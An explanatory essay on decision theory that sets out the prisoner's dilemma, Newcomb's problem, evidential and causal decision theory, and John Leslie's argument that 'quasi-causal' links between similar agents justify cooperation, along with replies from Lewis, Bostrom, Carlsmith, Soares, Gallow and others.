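# Quasi-causal links between similar agents and cooperation in decision theory

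## The prisoner's dilemma, Newcomb's problem and two rules for choosing

In decision theory, the study of how agents ought to choose, a quasi-causal link exists between two agents who reason so similarly that they reliably make the same choice, although neither affects the other. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) called this quasi-causation and held that for getting things done it is "just as good as true causation". If so, an agent facing a close copy of itself can have reason to make a sacrifice that would be pointless against anyone else, because the copy will make the same sacrifice. Many decision theorists deny this. The dispute centers on two problems, the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem, and on two rules for choosing that recommend different actions when the players in the first problem are alike or the predictor in the second is accurate.

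### The prisoner's dilemma

A prosecutor offers the same bargain to two prisoners held in separate cells. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both serve a token sentence. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

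The mathematician Albert Tucker made up a story of this kind to explain to psychologists a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had studied at the RAND Corporation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues in early 1950 to play it a hundred times. In repeated play, a player can reward or punish the other for earlier moves, which gives even a selfish player some reason to cooperate. The one-shot game removes that reason, because the players choose only once, without communicating, and neither can reward or punish the other afterwards.

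The players, Rose and Bill, can each "cooperate" (stay silent) or "defect" (confess). In each cell below, the first number is Rose's payoff and the second is Bill's.

| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Rose defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how much a player values an outcome, all things considered. They would already include any concern Rose had for Bill, so an appeal to kindness does not solve the puzzle. A game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever each player's payoffs have the same order, from highest to lowest: lone defector, joint cooperation, joint defection, lone cooperator.

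The payoffs in the table above can also be read as an exchange of gifts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with caps. Rose has a red cap but would prefer a blue one, Bill has a blue cap but would prefer a red one, and each must either keep their cap or give it to the other. Suppose each values their own cap at 1, the other's cap at 2, and both together at 3. If both keep their caps, each has 1. If they swap, each has 2. If only one gives their cap away, that person has 0 and the other has 3. Cooperating therefore means giving up 1 so that the other player gains 2.

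On this reading, Rose's payoff has two parts. One depends on what she does with her own cap, which she plainly controls, and the other depends on whether Bill's cap arrives.

The standard argument for defection relies on Rose having no control over Bill's choice. If Bill cooperates, Rose gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. She gets 1 more by defecting in either case, so she should defect. Decision theorists say that defection *dominates* cooperation, and they call this the dominance argument. To use it, Rose only needs to know her own payoffs, and she needs no opinion about Bill's character or intelligence. Bill can argue in the same way, and when both do so they get 1 each, though they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

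### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem has a single chooser. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that the chooser would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The chooser knows all of this except what the forecast was.

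Neal (2026) lists the conditions of Newcomb's problem in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, and two of them matter here. First, the predictor predicts by examining the chooser, and perhaps the chooser's history, rather than by seeing the future. Second, the chooser has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, when nothing the chooser thinks or does can change their contents.

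The argument for taking one box is that people who take only the opaque box almost always find a million in it, while people who take both almost always find it empty. So the chooser should expect about a million from taking one box and about a thousand from taking both.

The case for taking both boxes is a dominance argument. The million dollars is either already there or not. If it is, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way, the chooser gets $1,000 more by taking both.

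Philosophers have not settled the matter. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a 2009 survey with 931 responses, in which 31.4 per cent favoured two boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured one. In a 2020 survey, the figures were 39.0 and 31.2 per cent, according to Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem*.

People also seem not to fully trust their own side's argument. Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, pointed out that if the dominance argument is sound, the chooser should take both boxes even when the transparent one holds a single dollar. If the argument for one box is sound and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the chooser should leave the transparent box even when it holds 900,000 dollars. (The break-even sum is 980,000 dollars if utility rises in proportion to money.) Nozick thought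 few people would be comfortable with either conclusion, though he cited no experiment. He suggested that both arguments have some legitimate force and that a chooser should give each a weight.

Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem and differ only in inessential details.

### Expected utility and its two versions

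Dominance arguments sometimes fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she may as well not study. Her reasoning is wrong because whether she passes depends on whether she studies.

To allow for this, decision theorists rank acts by *expected utility*. They list the states the world might be in, take the utility of performing the act in each state, multiply it by the probability of that state if the agent performs the act, and add up the results:

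EU(a) = Σₛ P(s if a) × u(a, s)

Here *a* is the act, *s* runs over the possible states, and *u(a, s)* is the utility of doing *a* when the state is *s*. Suppose passing adds 10 to the student's utility, studying subtracts 1, and studying raises her chance of passing from 40 to 90 per cent. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and not studying has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should study.

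Nobody disputes that. What theorists dispute is how to understand "if" in "P(s if a)", and there are two main answers.

**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** uses ordinary conditional probability:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

P(s | a) is the probability that *a* and *s* are both true, divided by the probability that *a* is true. It measures how strongly one should believe *s* after learning that the agent does *a*. Neal stresses that the relevant beliefs are the chooser's own. They must account for everything else the chooser knows. A follower of EDT picks the act that would be the best news to learn they had chosen.

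**Causal decision theory (CDT)** uses the probability of what the act would bring about:

U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(a)) × u(a, s)

The *do* notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models. To calculate with do(a), one imagines an outside intervention that sets the act to *a*, cutting it off from its usual causes, and works out what follows. If the act has no effect on a state, setting the act leaves the state's probability unchanged, so P(s | do(a)) equals P(s). Everitt and colleagues describe the disagreement in these terms, with a follower of EDT using P(s | a) for a state that the act cannot affect and a follower of CDT using P(s).

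CDT has other formulations. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1981) builds it on statements of the form "if I were to do *a*, then *c* would happen". The versions differ in special cases but agree on Newcomb's problem.

### Common causes

The two formulas give different results when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Everitt and colleagues imagine a world in which a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also gives them unpleasant symptoms. Someone hands you a kitten, and you have to decide whether to pet it.

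Petting the kitten does not cause the symptoms, and the symptoms do not cause people to pet kittens, so the two are *causally independent*. They are also *correlated*, since people who pet kittens have the symptoms more often than people who do not. The correlation arises because the parasite is a *common cause*, which produces the petting and the symptoms by separate routes.

Some invented numbers show how this affects the calculation. Suppose half of all people carry the parasite, and all carriers and nobody else get the symptoms. Suppose also that 90 per cent of carriers pet kittens when they can, compared with 10 per cent of everybody else. Then 90 per cent of the people who pet a kitten are carriers, compared with 10 per cent of those who refrain. Petting a kitten has a utility of 1, and getting the symptoms has a utility of −10.

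- By EDT, petting comes to 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8 and refraining to −0.1 × 10 = −1. You should refrain.
- By CDT, the chance of symptoms is 50 per cent either way. Petting comes to 1 − 5 = −4 and refraining to −5. You should pet the kitten.

Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains the difference through an older version of the story, in which a genetic lesion makes people more inclined to smoke and more likely to get cancer. The evidential sum compares actual smokers with actual non-smokers, and the lesion is more common among the smokers. The causal sum compares an imagined population in which everyone smokes with one in which no one does. The lesion is equally common in both, because making people smoke does not change their genes.

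Most people side with CDT about the kitten, because refraining would avoid the bad news but do nothing about the parasite. Opinion is more divided on Newcomb's problem, which has a similar structure in that the chooser's makeup causes both the forecast and the choice. Neal calculates the expected values for a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 dollars, and taking both is worth 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 101,000 dollars. Under CDT, the million has some fixed probability *q* of being in the box, so taking one box is worth *q* × 1,000,000 dollars and taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more, whatever *q* is.

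The two rules disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. If the predictor is right with probability *R*, EDT favours taking one box whenever *R* × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000 + (1 − *R*) × 1,000,000, which is true when *R* is above 0.5005.

### Playing against a perfect twin

Suppose Rose now plays the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect replica of herself. The twin has the same beliefs, desires and way of thinking, and faces the same choice. Lewis traces this version of the game to Nozick's 1969 paper. Heighn's *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the usual set-up, in which the players sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and both know that they reason in the same way. Neither player's choice causes the other's, but both choices have a common cause in whatever made the players alike.

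Under EDT, Rose asks what to expect given each of her choices. Since the twin is perfect, the probability that the twin cooperates is 1 given that Rose cooperates and 0 given that she defects.

- V(cooperate) = 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2
- V(defect) = 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 1

She compares 2 with 1, and cooperates.

Under CDT, she assigns a probability *p* to the twin cooperating and uses the same *p* to evaluate each act, because nothing she does can affect the twin's choice.

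- U(cooperate) = *p* × 2 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 2*p*
- U(defect) = *p* × 3 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 + 2*p*

Defecting is better by exactly 1, whatever *p* is. If Rose expects her twin to cooperate, she compares 2 for cooperating with 3 for defecting. If she notices that she is about to defect and concludes that her twin will do the same, she compares 0 with 1. So she and her twin both defect and get 1 each.

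The gift reading shows how the two calculations differ. Under both rules, Rose counts the 1 she gives up by cooperating. Under EDT she also counts the 2 she will receive from her twin, since the twin gives exactly when she does. Under CDT she leaves out the twin's 2, because her choice does not affect whether she receives it. Nozick's proposal to give each argument a weight does not avoid the choice between the rules. With these payoffs EDT favours cooperation by 1 and CDT favours defection by 1, so the argument with the greater weight decides.

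A defender of cooperation can object that Rose's causal sum gives weight to outcomes she knows will not happen. She is certain that she and her twin will match, so neither of them will get 3 or 0. The causal theorist answers that those payoffs count because they show what would happen if she chose otherwise. If both players cooperate, Rose would have got 3 by defecting, because her twin would still have cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same reply for Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, where the one-boxer is certain of a million but would still have done better by taking both boxes.

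That answer depends on what stays the same when we imagine Rose choosing differently. She would have gained by defecting if the twin's choice does not change, but lost if it changes with hers. The kitten case does not obviously settle this, because whether people have the parasite does not depend on what they conclude about petting, whereas the twin chooses through the same reasoning that Rose is now going through. An imperfect twin would change the expected payoffs but leave the same puzzle of whether Rose, in making up her mind, settles the twin's choice or only learns about it.

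## Quasi-causation: what you ensure without causing

Leslie argues in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* that an agent can ensure that a replica acts a certain way without causing it to. He argues largely through stories because he thinks people will judge messy cases better if they first picture a clean, idealised one.

### The symmetric universe

A traveller crossing a plain comes to what looks like a gigantic mirror, pushes a hand against it, and feels flesh instead of glass. The flesh belongs to the traveller's double, because the universe has two halves that are exact mirror images of each other. The universe must also be deterministic, meaning that its state at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Otherwise chance would have made the two move differently. Leslie thinks people can still choose freely in a deterministic world, a view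 called compatibilism.

When the traveller throws a stone and kills a bird, the double throws another stone and kills another bird. Leslie denies that the traveller has thrown both stones. The two halves do interact, since the traveller and the double can see each other and collide painfully, but the double's hand accelerates the second stone. Likewise, if the traveller sees a snake creeping up on the double, the traveller is frightened by the other snake, which must be creeping up behind the traveller. Each of them runs because of their own fear.

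Even so, the traveller can count on the second chicken's neck being wrung, because wringing one in the near half of the universe ensures that another is wrung in the far half.

### Causing, having evidence and ensuring

Leslie separates three relations. The traveller's hand *causes* the near stone to fly but does nothing to the far one. The traveller's decision is *evidence* that the far stone will fly, because someone who knows about the symmetry can infer one throw from the other. By deciding to throw, the traveller also *ensures* that the double throws, in the sense that if the traveller were to throw, the double would too.

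Evidence concerns what a person believes or is justified in believing, while ensuring, as Leslie describes it, is a fact about the two throwers that doesn't depend on what either believes. A traveller who had never come upon the mirror would therefore still ensure the second throw, despite having no evidence of it.

He calls this kind of ensuring "quasi-causing" and concedes that the word is ugly. The "quasi-" marks that no true causation takes place.

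Everyday speech is less strict, and people might well say that the double drops a rock "because" the traveller drops one. Leslie supports this with examples from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, who observed in 1988 that we explain some things by a sameness that does not itself cause them. Two electrons accelerate at the same rate because the forces on them are the same. Lamb fetches the same price at two auctions because supply and demand stand in the same relation at both. Two squash balls rebound at similar speeds because both are rubber and equally warm.

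He then goes further and suggests that one squash ball will rebound to about eleven inches "because" the other has just done so. In Jackson and Pettit's examples, something two things share explains why they match, but here one of the two explains the other. A listener could easily take the sentence to mean only that we can predict the second bounce from the first. So ordinary usage supports a "because" without causation, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that one replica's act accounts for the other's.

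### What counts as a replica

On Leslie's minimal definition, quasi-causation requires only that people, animals or things behave sufficiently alike because of similarities in their natures. They don't need to be intelligent. If two similar marbles fall from similar heights onto similar surfaces, Leslie is willing to say that one marble's rebound quasi-causes the other's, though he admits that this would teach nobody anything. Replicas also don't need the same inner structure. Two bows can shoot arrows at the same speed although the grain of their wood differs. A man and a frog are replicas of each other to the extent that both pull back a limb when a pin pricks it.

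He also suggests that evolution may favour such similarities. If all the wolves in a pack become willing to risk attacking a bison at the same level of hunger, they will attack together. This is speculation, and he reports no observations of wolves.

Acts that match by coincidence are not linked by quasi-causation. Suppose one person swallows twenty aspirins hoping for a cure and another swallows twenty hoping to die. The acts match, but not because of any basic similarity between the two people, so neither act quasi-causes the other. Leslie also limits quasi-causation to behaviour, excluding the genes or other shared factors behind it.

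Leslie argues that quasi-causation is compatible with the behaviour having shared ordinary causes. He imagines several colonels, out of contact with one another, who all refuse an especially disgusting order. One could object that their training, or a decency they had before they enlisted, caused each refusal and leaves nothing for quasi-causation to explain. Leslie replies that each colonel can be confident that by refusing he quasi-causes the others to refuse only because similar causes are at work in all of them. On this view, an act has its ordinary causes and also as many quasi-causes as the agent has replicas, even infinitely many.

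Quasi-causation also comes in degrees. A poor replica usually, but not always, acts as its original does, so the original ensures only that the replica tends to act the same way. Leslie thinks almost every actual case is imperfect in this way.

These additions have changed the idea considerably. In the symmetric universe, the double could not fail to throw, but by the end of the article quasi-causal correlations are "simply non-magical behavioural similarities under another name". He stresses the absence of magic, whereas Neal attributes one-boxing to "quasi-magical thinking", a phrase from the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. If quasi-causation is only similarity with a natural explanation, nobody need deny that it exists, and psychologists can measure it. But its existence does not show that an agent should count it as a way of getting things done. That conclusion requires the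 persuasive features of the chicken case to carry over to near-copies, and renaming the similarity does not show that they do.

### An earlier replica

Replicas need not act at the same time. In Leslie's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is a Professor Laplace, and the chooser has already faced the two boxes twenty thousand times, often deciding at the last moment and as randomly as possible. Each time, the opaque box has held a note with the professor's forecast. When the forecast was two-boxing, the box held no money, and when it was one-boxing, the box held a million dollars. Every forecast has been right.

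Leslie sets aside backward causation as too strange an explanation of this record, though if taking both boxes caused the professor to have forecast it, the chooser would do best to take one. He supposes instead that the world is deterministic and that the professor runs a computer model of the chooser, the boxes and whatever else might influence the choice. The model runs faster than real life, so the modelled chooser decides before the real one does. Suppose the real chooser then opens the transparent box as well as the opaque one.

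1. The model is a replica of the chooser, so by opening the transparent box the chooser quasi-causes the model to have opened a modelled transparent box some time ago.
2. The professor saw the model do this and, for that reason, put nothing in the opaque box.
3. The chooser opens the opaque box and finds it empty.

Only step 1 runs backwards, and it involves no causation. The model's own earlier states caused it to open the modelled box. Steps 2 and 3 are ordinary forward causation. Leslie concludes that a chooser who wants the million should leave the transparent box shut.

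He adds that because quasi-causation is reciprocal, whatever the order in time, one could equally say that the model's choice quasi-causes the chooser's later one. He also claims that quasi-causation avoids an objection to backward causation, that the past is no longer there to be influenced, because quasi-causation does not alter the past. But a two-boxer can use the same fact, since the dominance argument requires only that nothing the chooser does affects what the professor has already done. Lewis, who had already described prediction by replica in 1979, sided with the two-boxers.

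Some people might use the problem to argue against determinism. In a deterministic world, a demon with enough knowledge could play the professor's part, and it would then be rational to pay a small fortune to open only the opaque box. But paying could never be rational, they would argue, because taking both boxes cannot make a million dollars vanish, so the world cannot be deterministic. Leslie answers that paying would be perfectly rational, because quasi-causation is as good as causation for guaranteeing that a box is empty. His answer depends on the same claim as the rest of his case.

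He does not expect anyone to build the professor's machine. Scanning a brain in enough detail would probably destroy it with X-rays, and quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can know the positions and speeds of its particles. Even a tiny error in the starting state could soon make the model diverge from the real brain.

### The replica behind the screen

The next day the professor sets up a prisoner's dilemma. The chooser sits opposite a computer replica so faithful that its screen looks like a mirror. Each has two buttons, marked CONFESS and DON'T. The chooser wins minutes of freedom from prison as follows.

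| | Replica pushes CONFESS | Replica pushes DON'T |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooser pushes CONFESS** | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |
| **Chooser pushes DON'T** | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Before deciding, the chooser tests the replica by sticking out their tongue, biting it, and waving both arms anticlockwise. The figure on the screen does the same. The chooser then pretends to blow their nose and suddenly reaches for CONFESS, and the figure's hand shoots forward at the same instant. Leslie thinks the sensible thing to do now is push DON'T.

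The dominance argument favours CONFESS, which earns an extra thousand minutes whatever the replica does. Leslie presents this as a protest that the computer might go wrong at the last moment, so that the two choices could differ. He replies that it would be a mistake to act on this tiny chance and ignore the far likelier outcomes in which the choices match. This is a fair reply to someone who hopes for a malfunction, but a causal theorist would count the payoffs for unmatched choices even if the machine could never fail, as in Rose's game with her perfect twin.

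Leslie's more important objection is that the dominance argument treats the two choices as if they were disconnected. To show the mistake, he replaces the computer with an actor who watches the chooser, tries to copy every move and occasionally fails. The table stays the same, and CONFESS still gives a thousand minutes more in each column. But if the actor succeeds, say, 99 per cent of the time, pushing DON'T is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 minutes on average, and pushing CONFESS is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. Leslie concludes that anyone who reads the table column by column and pushes CONFESS can expect a long time in prison.

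Leslie is right about the actor. The actor's push depends causally on the chooser's, so the dominance argument fails, as it did for the student and her exam, and CDT also recommends DON'T. But the comparison does not show that the argument also fails when the link is quasi-causal. To show that, Leslie needs his premise that quasi-causal links are as good as causal ones at guaranteeing things, which his opponents deny.

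He supports the premise by appealing to what people would do. He presumes that after hours of watching the replica match every gesture, nobody would really push CONFESS on the ground that the link was "mere quasi-causation". But the story also brings ordinary causation to mind, because a figure that matches every movement at once is what a hidden wire from the chooser's chair to the screen would produce. Suppose the chooser thinks such a wire may exist, and that it would make the figure copy the final push 99 per cent of the time. CDT favours DON'T by 979,000 minutes if the wire exists and CONFESS by 1,000 if it does not, so a follower of CDT should push DON'T as soon as the chance of a wire exceeds 1 in 980. A reader's reluctance to push CONFESS may therefore come from a faint suspicion of real control, which would make it poor evidence for quasi-control.

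Nozick wrote that Newcomb's problem offers only "the illusion of influence". Leslie grants that this is not real influence, just as a fake diamond is not a real diamond. But a fake diamond is still a real object and can be useful, and he argues that quasi-influence can be useful too. If so, the apparent dominance of one option over the other may be the illusion in these cases.

### Whether ensuring is more than a true conditional

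The argument now depends on what ensuring means. Leslie explains it by the conditional "if I were to throw stones then he would", and adds only the similarity that makes the conditional true. This leaves open why the conditional should be true and whether its truth would be enough.

Strong evidence does not guarantee a conditional of this kind. In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom imagines that Adam and Eve, the first two people, know that any child of theirs would lead to billions of descendants. They resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If Adam reasons as if he were a random sample from everyone who will ever live, he should think it extremely unlikely that he is one of the first two of billions of people. He should therefore expect to have no child, which means he should expect a deer, so his resolution is strong evidence that one will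 come. But suppose Adam never made the resolution. Bostrom argues that if he had, almost certainly no deer would have come.

Bostrom reaches that verdict using a simplified version of David Lewis's theory of conditionals. He looks for the possible world in which Adam forms the resolution and which otherwise most resembles the actual world in its laws and in its history up to that moment. The same method casts doubt on the traveller's power over the double. Suppose the traveller in fact keeps hold of the stone. In a deterministic universe, a throw is inconsistent with the same past and the same laws, so to imagine one we must allow some small departure from them. A single departure in the traveller's brain would be enough, but it would change nothing in the double's brain, so the double would still keep hold of the other stone. Two throws would require a second, matching departure in the double's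 brain.

Whether we should imagine the second departure depends on why the universe is symmetric. If symmetry is one of its laws, we should imagine both departures, but if the halves merely happened to start out alike, imagining only one is the smaller change. Leslie writes that the double could not fail to throw, "granted that he really was my double", which holds the symmetry fixed while the traveller's act varies. He does not argue for holding it fixed, and determinism alone does not require it.

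*Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes two copies of a deterministic program in identical simulated rooms, each choosing between sending the other a million dollars and taking a thousand. A comment on it sharpens the difficulty. Suppose both programs take the thousand. The commenter points out that neither could have done anything else, given its code and inputs, so "if you had cooperated" assumes a contradiction. In formal logic anything follows from a contradiction, so one can prove both that the twin would have cooperated too and that it would still have defected.

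Even so, the link between perfect replicas differs from most evidential links. In Carlsmith's example, each program has a whiteboard, and whatever one program writes also appears on the other's board. Neither program could make the boards differ, even if it stood to win ten million dollars for doing so. A barometer, Bostrom's stock example of a sign that is not a cause, is different. Its falling needle indicates rain, but anyone can push the needle down on a dry day. Only someone outside the set-up could do the equivalent to the programs, by reaching into one simulation and forcing its pen. The *do* in CDT's formula stands for this kind of outside intervention, so by that measure neither program affects the other. Leslie's traveller decides from inside the universe and cannot intervene in this way.

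Even if the conditional is true, it may not give the traveller any power over the double. *Lewis on what we can do* (Pruss 2010) sets out a principle that might seem to supply that power: if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did, then I can make B happen. Lewis denied this principle. He held that in a deterministic world I can act otherwise than I do, and that a law of nature would be broken if I did, but that I cannot make a law break. Leslie could agree, since he says that the traveller cannot make the double throw. But then he has only a conditional that holds because two agents have similar natures. If we keep the symmetry in place, the conditional is more than evidence, since it concerns what would happen and not only what someone should expect, but Leslie has not shown that it is anything beyond a true conditional. His answer, that the far bird dies every time, does not explain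 why such a conditional gives the traveller a reason to throw when the throw does nothing to the second stone.

### Reciprocity and control

Carlsmith writes of "controlling" the other program, and one commenter objected that the right word was "correlated". Leslie prefers "quasi-control", but his claim that it is reciprocal raises the same worry. Control ordinarily runs in one direction, as when a driver turns a steering wheel. But if the traveller's choice settles the double's, the double's choice settles the traveller's in the same sense. We would expect this symmetry between any two things that match because of what they share. Two identical clocks, set together, show noon at the same time, and nobody thinks that either controls the other.

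Nate Soares offers a different account of who controls what in *notes on can you control the past*, a commentary that includes an exchange with Carlsmith. Soares imagines himself and Carlsmith playing a stag hunt, a game in which both do best by hunting a stag together but a player who tries it alone gets nothing. Each does the same simple calculation and reaches the same answer. Soares holds that the calculation controls both players and that neither player controls the other. They would probably fail to match in a task that drew on more of what makes each of them who they are, such as drawing a picture to make a child laugh, even with a bonus for identical pictures. Carlsmith replied that the stag hunt could still give him a sense of control, but that the dispute might soon become one about the best way to talk.

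Soares is willing to say that you control distant events when exact copies of your whole mind are involved, because "you" then refers to every copy at once. That would remove the puzzle about reciprocity, since a single agent would be acting in two places. It would also remove Leslie's topic, because Leslie treats the traveller and the double as two agents, each afraid of their own snake, and asks what one can do about the other.

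Reciprocity is a stronger objection to the word "control" than to his practical advice. A prisoner does not need to decide for both prisoners. It is enough that the two choices would match whichever button the prisoner pushed, and this can be true for each of them.

### Responsibility for a replica's acts

Leslie extends the idea from choice to responsibility. If the traveller and the double each commit a murder, each causes one death and ensures two. He holds that sharing this responsibility does not reduce it. In a political party whose members were all exactly alike, every member would be responsible for the whole turnout, and it would be no excuse that all the others were too.

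The two murderers, the traveller and his double, each ensure two deaths, but only two people die in total. Leslie explains this by reciprocity, since both murderers ensure the same two deaths. He also suggests that people tempted to murder may have some quasi-causal influence over others like themselves, perhaps centuries earlier or later. He reports finding no "immensely strong reason" to treat quasi-causal responsibility as entirely different, morally, from causal responsibility.

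There is at least a fairly strong case for counting the second death when the traveller decides what to do, but not when we assign blame. Before the murders, a traveller who accepts the conditional should count both lives, because refraining would spare both victims. Afterwards, when we ask whom to blame, the second victim's killer is the double, who chose freely by Leslie's own compatibilism. Several people can bear full blame for one death, as when conspirators plan it together, but the traveller and the double need never have heard of each other. A murderer who never came upon the mirror would ensure the second death without being able to know about it, and we usually excuse people for consequences they could not have known about.

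## The causalist reply: similar choices without influence

Leslie took the idea of the replica from David Lewis and complained that Lewis would not "bow before" the force of his own points. Lewis accepted that a good enough replica would almost certainly choose as he did, but denied that this gave him any reason to cooperate with it.

### How a fellow prisoner becomes a predictor

Lewis starts by swapping the prison sentences for money. Each prisoner can take a thousand dollars or leave it. A prisoner who leaves it gets nothing for doing so, but the other prisoner then receives a million. Lewis calls taking the thousand "ratting", because he considers it rational. Three facts describe each prisoner's position:

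1. I can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. I may also receive a million, but nothing I do now affects whether I receive it.
3. I receive the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves their thousand.

Newcomb's problem differs only in that I receive the million if and only if a predictor forecasts that I will leave my thousand. Lewis removes this difference in four steps.

- The forecast need not come before the choice. What matters is that the choice has no effect on it, and that could be just as true of a simultaneous or later forecast.
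- Nobody has to forecast anything. It is enough that some process goes on whose outcome would justify a forecast, and that the million depends on this outcome.
- Simulation is such a process. One could make a replica of me, put it in a replica of my situation, and see whether it takes its thousand.
- The replica that is easiest to find is another person in the same situation, such as my fellow prisoner.

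Each prisoner now gets the million only if the other does not take their own thousand, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Lewis concludes that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. Each prisoner makes the choice in one problem and plays the predictor's role in the other.

The other prisoner can be a poor replica and EDT can still favour leaving the thousand. Lewis averages the probability that the replica matches me if I take the thousand and the probability that it matches me if I leave it. EDT favours leaving it when this average is above (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is measured in dollars, the threshold is 0.5005, as it was for Newcomb's predictor. The threshold is higher in Rose's original game. She loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2 if Bill cooperates, so *r* is 0.5 and Bill has to match her more than 75 per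 cent of the time.

The equivalence favours neither side. Someone who takes one box because one-boxers usually find a million should, for the same reason, cooperate with a partner who is similar enough. Lewis would take both boxes and rat, however alike the partners are and however sure they are of choosing alike. He relies on the dominance argument that his choice does not affect his partner's, so ratting gains him a thousand dollars whatever his partner does. He adds that the puzzle cannot be dismissed as fanciful, since prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". Leslie retorted that this could make Lewis's own conclusion deplorable. Even if it does, that does not show where the argument goes wrong.

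### Whether the two problems are really one

Howard Sobel and José Luis Bermúdez have challenged the equivalence by asking what the prisoners believe about each other. In *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, Badici (2023) defends Lewis against both.

Sobel noticed that two prisoners can be almost certain to match although neither choice is evidence of the other. Suppose Rose is 99 per cent sure that she will defect and, on separate grounds, 99 per cent sure that Bill will. She is then about 98 per cent sure that they will match. But if she cooperated, she would still give Bill only a 1 per cent chance of cooperating, so EDT also recommends defecting. Badici accepts cases like this one but denies that they count against Lewis, because Bill is Rose's replica only if he reasons as she does, and here he merely makes the same choice. Leslie made the same distinction when he refused to link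 two people who each swallow twenty aspirins for different reasons.

Bermúdez raises a deeper objection. He argues that in a real prisoner's dilemma, each player must take all four outcomes seriously. A player who treats the other as a reliable predictor is confident that their choices will match, and so can't take seriously the two outcomes in which they differ. He concludes that the more closely the game resembles Newcomb's problem, the less it is a real prisoner's dilemma. Badici answers that Lewis never required such confidence. With a thousand and a million dollars at stake, a replica that matches 51 per cent of the time is reliable enough to make the dilemma a Newcomb problem, and a player facing one has good reason to take all four outcomes seriously.

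That answer works for ordinary prisoners but not for Rose and her perfect twin, who both know that two of the four outcomes will not happen. To explain why those outcomes should still influence a choice, Lewis relies on a particular way of understanding "would".

### Two readings of "if I had thrown"

Leslie says that if the traveller had thrown a stone, the double would have thrown one too, whereas Lewis says that if he had not ratted, his partner's choice would not have changed. Ordinary English allows both kinds of statement.

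Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates this with someone who faced a perfect predictor, took both boxes and walked away with 1,000 dollars. Each of these can sound true:

- If you had taken one box, the predictor would have forecast that, so you would have got a million.
- If you had taken one box, the predictor would still have forecast two, so you would have got nothing.

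The statement that ends in a million is a *backtracking counterfactual*, which supposes a different act and works back to what would have had to come before it. People often talk this way. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man who always insists on eight hours of sleep, and who went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. If he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. People who agree with this don't think that getting up early changes when he went to bed.

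CDT uses the non-backtracking reading, on which we change the act and whatever it influences, and leave everything else as it was. If Rose in fact defects, then on this reading her twin would still have defected had she cooperated. On the backtracking reading, Rose must have reasoned differently to cooperate, and since her twin reasons as she does, the twin would have cooperated too. So Leslie's conditional is true on the backtracking reading and false on CDT's. It would still be false on CDT's reading even if the symmetry of his universe were a law of nature, because the traveller's throw would still have no influence on the double's.

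Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, used backtracking conditionals to defend one-boxing. A chooser who holds the forecast fixed while varying the choice has to imagine a world in which the predictor fails, despite being almost certain that the forecast is right. Backtracking conditionals are appealing because they keep the predictor accurate whichever choice the chooser imagines.

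Elga (2020), in the short comic play *Newcomb University*, calls such statements "Horgan conditionals" and has a professor use them to justify giving a visitor an electric shock. A device has scanned the professor's brain to predict whether she will shock the visitor today. If it predicted that she would, it left the visitor alone last week. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it made sure that the visitor received twenty shocks last week. The professor reasons that if she fires her stun gun, the visitor will almost certainly have had one shock in total, and if she refrains, twenty. She takes aim out of kindness, while the visitor, who remembers last week, begs her to stop. On the non-backtracking reading the visitor is right, since the shock can only add one to the existing total. Elga notes that Horgan later preferred an argument for one-boxing that doesn't use these conditionals.

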